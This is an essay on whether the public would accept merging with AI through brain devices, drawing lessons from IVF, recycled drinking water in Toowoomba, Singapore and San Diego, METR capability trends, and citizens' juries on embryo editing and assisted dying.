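Americans accepted IVF without a dedicated regulator, but merging with AI would probably need one more than IVF did. Hardly any user could check what an AI was doing inside their own head, while parents can often see for themselves that a baby is well. The regulator would have to judge whether the AI shared its user's goals, which takes different skills from judging whether an electrode causes infection.

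Lawmakers could set a limit as clear as the 14-day rule for embryo research by allowing devices that read from a healthy brain and prohibiting devices that write to it. An inspector could check which kind a company had built. This limit would prohibit merging, which requires writing to the brain. A cap on the strength of stimulation would allow some merging, but few members of the public would understand it.

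People who objected to IVF did not have to use it. Optional merging could give objectors the same choice, at least formally, but universal merging could not. If only a small group of overseers merged, objectors could avoid the operation but would still be subject to the overseers' decisions.

### Recycled drinking water

Recycled drinking water is a better case than IVF for seeing what happens when a technology plainly disgusts people and reaches them whether they want it or not. Treatment plants can turn sewage into water at least as pure as ordinary tap water, and once a city adds it to the supply, every household receives it.

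For *Psychological aspects of the rejection of recycled water* (Rozin, Haddad and colleagues, 2015), researchers approached 2,680 people in train stations and other public places in five American metropolitan areas. Asked whether they would drink recycled water that was certified safe, 49% said yes, 38% were uncertain and 13% said no. About 400 of them also rated how willing they would be to drink various kinds of water.

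| Kind of water | Average willingness (0–10) |
|---|---|
| Raw sewage | 0.5 |
| Sewage after skimming and two kinds of filtering | 4.1 |
| Sewage boiled, evaporated and condensed | 5.0 |
| Tap water | 7.0 |
| Bottled spring water | 9.1 |

People preferred tap water to condensed water, even though condensed water is purer. Those who had refused recycled water rated condensed water only 1.3, compared with 5.3 for tap water. Rozin and colleagues explain this by an intuition of contagion, the sense that something that has touched filth stays tainted even after all the filth is removed. People who refused recycled water were somewhat more disgust-sensitive than those who accepted it. In a second study, of 432 students, disgust sensitivity correlated at 0.41 with discomfort at drinking filtered wastewater. This correlation is stronger than most in research on GM food, as one might expect for water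 that was once sewage.

People's refusal to drink recycled water was not always as firm as it sounded. About a quarter of respondents to one version of the questionnaire agreed that no treatment could ever make the water good enough for them, including 19% of those who had just said they would drink it.

In July 2006, when its reservoirs were about 20% full, the Australian city of Toowoomba held a referendum on recycled water, and 62% voted no. *When Public Opposition Defeats Alternative Water Projects* (Hurlimann and Dolnicar, 2010) describes how the council announced a recycling scheme in July 2005 and planned to spend three years explaining it. Within three weeks opponents had formed Citizens Against Drinking Sewage, and by February 2006 they had 10,000 signatures. The federal government then made its funding depend on a referendum, which left the council ten weeks to carry out its three-year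 programme.

Disgust contributed to the result, but opponents had other arguments. They feared that the city would become known as "Poowoomba" and that food companies would leave. They also pointed out that the council would not call the recycled water completely safe, and that it would make up a quarter of the supply, a high share by international standards.

Singapore introduced recycled water much more gradually. According to its National Library Board (2009), the government considered the idea in 1972, built an experimental plant in 1974 and closed it a year later because the technology was too expensive and unreliable. It revived the project in 1998 and opened a demonstration plant in 2000. In 2002 officials took journalists abroad to see recycled water in use, and the prime minister led 60,000 people in a toast with the water, which Singapore calls NEWater.

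In an October 2002 poll, 82% of Singaporeans said they would drink NEWater directly, and another 16% said they would drink it mixed with reservoir water. Goh (2003) cited these figures in *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at the official launch*, where he announced that NEWater would at first make up just under 1% of daily consumption. The government chose to mix it into reservoirs partly to make it easier to accept. Most NEWater still goes to industry, according to PUB's *NEWater Visitor Centre to close on 31 July* (2024), so Singaporeans have accepted only a fairly small amount of it in their taps.

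Third World Centre's *Singapore's approach to water governance holds lessons for others* (2017) argues that education would not have been enough without public trust in the water agency. It also helped that Singapore wanted to depend less on water from Malaysia and that, as Rozin and colleagues observe, a determined minority has less power to obstruct the government in Singapore than in the United States. Singaporeans accepted NEWater without being asked to vote on it.

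San Diego is a more encouraging example for winning public support in an open democracy. *Let's talk about Toowoomba*, a presentation by the Australian water industry association WSAA, describes how San Diego dropped a water recycling plan in the late 1990s after a mayoral candidate called it "toilet to tap". The city later built a demonstration plant and offered tours and tastings. Support rose from 26% in 2004 to 73% in 2012 and 79% in 2019.

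### How long acceptance takes

San Diego won the support of almost three quarters of residents about fifteen years after dropping its plan. Britain legalised embryo research twelve years after the first IVF birth. Singapore needed five years even after it revived the project, and the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Singapore's Water Story from the Regenerative Lens* describes the whole effort as taking decades.

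AI is improving on a much shorter timescale. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimated that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued for three years, time horizons would double ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, and the best public models would complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person more than thirteen years of full-time work.

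The trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change in either direction would put three-year growth between about 550-fold and 2,200-fold.

A more serious problem is that benchmark tasks may not resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's own data on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the doubling time was right, AI's performance on real work would lag its benchmark performance by about eighteen months, which would be little help to a campaign that needs fifteen years. But Naam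 also finds that the gap is growing, so AI may be improving much more slowly at real work. A thousandfold longer time horizon also doesn't make an AI a thousand times as dangerous.

An emergency might speed up public acceptance of merging with AI. When Hurlimann and Dolnicar interviewed Toowoomba residents in 2008, with reservoirs down to 11% of capacity, most of those who first reacted badly to recycled water changed their minds when asked to consider necessity. But the danger from AI is harder to understand than a water shortage, and even experts disagree about how serious it is. An AI emergency might also leave no time to fit millions of people with devices.

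The comparison is a problem for proponents of merging even if METR's trend slows. They assume that AI will soon far surpass people and that nobody will stop it. If they are right, the public may well not accept merging in time. If governments could delay AI for the fifteen years that persuasion might take, the second assumption would be false, and alignment researchers could use that time too.

### The case for gradual acceptance

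Optimists could reply that people can come to merge with AI through small steps that each seem reasonable, so nobody has to persuade the public to merge. Patients would come first, since most Americans already favour brain chips for paralysed people. Non-surgical devices would follow, perhaps using ultrasound as Merge Labs plans. Many people would find these more acceptable than implants, and a headset would also be easy to take off. People might wear one at work to dictate silently, then let its AI suggest phrases, and later rely on it to remember names and plan their day.

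Smartphones spread in a similar way. Few people in 1990 would have agreed to carry a device that could record their location all day, but most adults in rich countries now do. Rozin and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how well they will adapt and that familiarity can reduce the sense of threat. The spread of recycled drinking water also supports the optimists. WSAA counts about 15 cities worldwide that had adopted it by 2006, and about 40 roughly fifteen years later.

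This is a plausible account of how the number of users could grow, but people can use a technology without consenting to everything that comes with it. A person may buy a phone to call their children without approving of how app makers compete for their attention. If a company turned a headset into part of its user's mind through a series of updates, the user might accept every update without ever deciding to merge.

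Rozin and colleagues discuss a similar shortcut for water. They write that the simplest solution would arguably be to add more and more recycled water without telling anyone, and let people discover later that they had been drinking it safely. They warn that this would damage public trust in the authorities and raise serious ethical problems. Singapore also started with a tiny amount, but the prime minister announced it. Gradual merging could also be legitimate if companies explained what each step would change and let users stop at any of them.

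Competition could take away that freedom to stop. Suppose a merged lawyer finishes in a day what takes an unmerged colleague a week. If the firm promotes whoever gets the most done, the colleague will be under pressure to merge even if nobody orders it. The microchip laws in American states would not help, because they prohibit only compulsion. Refusing might also carry a stigma, as it did for the disabled cashier in Sample and colleagues' experiments. High uptake in such a profession would be poor evidence of consent, because many users might have preferred that nobody merged.

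Governments could give people who refuse to merge stronger protection, such as by limiting what merged people may do in exams or some jobs. These limits would make consent more genuine, but they would also weaken the incentive to merge, which the optimists are relying on to speed adoption.

### When a government may override aversion

Shortly before the Toowoomba vote, the economist Quiggin (2006) argued in *Vote Yes in Toowoomba* that people who dislike recycled water are free to buy chemically identical spring water instead, which costs about a dollar a litre, compared with about a dollar per thousand litres for tap water. But he said they should not make their fellow citizens suffer for "irrational squeamishness".

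Quiggin distinguishes between refusing something for oneself and preventing others from having it. This argument supports optional merging, since a majority can fairly permit a neighbour's implant if the only objection is that it seems repellent. It does not support compulsory merging, which would be like making people drink the water.

It also assumes that people can afford to refuse. At Quiggin's price, a person who drinks two litres a day would spend about $730 a year on bottled water, and a family of four nearly $3,000. Some poor families could not afford that, and would still have to wash in the recycled water. Refusing to merge could cost far more if it meant losing a career.

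A government sometimes has good reason to impose something people can't avoid, but it should do so only if other people would otherwise face serious harm and no less intrusive measure would prevent it. Officials should also have told the public the truth about the risks, and a later government should be able to reverse the decision.

Queensland's government came fairly close to meeting this test during the drought. In January 2007 the premier broke a promise to hold a referendum on recycled water for Brisbane, saying there was no alternative. The state later planned a pipeline from Brisbane's main reservoir that would bring recycled water to Toowoomba, where people had voted against it. Broken promises damage trust, and desalination might have been an alternative, but the shortage was real and the state could turn the scheme off.

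Hurlimann and Dolnicar expected Toowoomba residents to resent this, but their interviews and a 2009 survey of 200 residents found little sign of it. In the survey, 28% agreed that the authorities should supply recycled water without asking the public. The residents had not yet had to drink recycled water, which weakens this as evidence of acceptance. Heavy rain had refilled Brisbane's reservoirs, and the state had decided to add recycled water only when they fell below 40%.

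Compulsory merging would fail the test on present evidence. A less intrusive measure, such as slowing AI development or giving everyone access to well-aligned AI on a phone, might prevent the same harm. Merging could also be very hard to reverse once people depended on it to think. An operation on a person's brain also needs a much stronger justification than a change to the water supply.

### What public deliberation has changed

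A citizens' jury or assembly brings a small group together for several days to hear experts, argue and make recommendations. It could give people more time than Toowoomba's voters had and show whether they are still averse to merging with AI after careful discussion.

In September 2022, 21 people spent four days discussing whether a British government should ever consider changing the law to allow the editing of human embryos for serious genetic conditions. They voted 17 to 4 in favour, according to Wellcome Connecting Science's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022). Jurors also scored their views from 0 (never) to 10 (the government should be debating a change now). The number giving a 9 or 10 rose from five in the second trial vote to thirteen in the final vote. In both votes, 19 jurors scored above the midpoint and two below it. Discussion between those votes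 seems to have made supporters more certain without winning over opponents.

For merging, the jurors' conditions are more relevant than their votes. They wanted people to be able to refuse embryo editing and "be in no way disadvantaged", and they proposed legal protection against discrimination both for people who had used it and for people who had not. They also opposed using it for enhancement. So even a group that strongly favoured editing embryos to prevent disease distinguished treatment from enhancement, as respondents did in the surveys on brain implants.

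The organisers recruited these jurors through patient groups, and all had personal or family experience of genetic disease, so they were not a cross-section of the public. Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023), in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report*, also observed that when jurors from ethnic minorities raised unequal access to healthcare, the point got little attention in the table discussions. An assembly on merging could have the same problem if its keenest members were people who expected to benefit.

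Deliberation can also drive people apart. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* reports on a New Zealand jury that could not agree on whether to change the law. Beforehand, most of the fifteen jurors favoured a change, some were uncertain and one was opposed. Afterwards, nine were firmly in favour and five firmly against, and four of those five had previously been uncertain or supportive. Nine still wanted a referendum, down from twelve, so most did not see their discussion as a substitute for a public vote.

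The question a jury is asked also matters. According to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*, an Australian jury considered under what conditions human genome editing might be acceptable. A similar question about merging with AI would let people who dislike the idea say what protections they would want, such as a right to work without a device, before deciding whether to support it.

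An assembly on merging would also have to decide what to assume. The organisers of the British jury told its members to assume that embryo editing would be completely accurate, so that they could focus on the ethics. An assembly could likewise assume that the AI shared its users' goals, but any approval the assembly gave would then apply only to a real AI that had been shown to share them.
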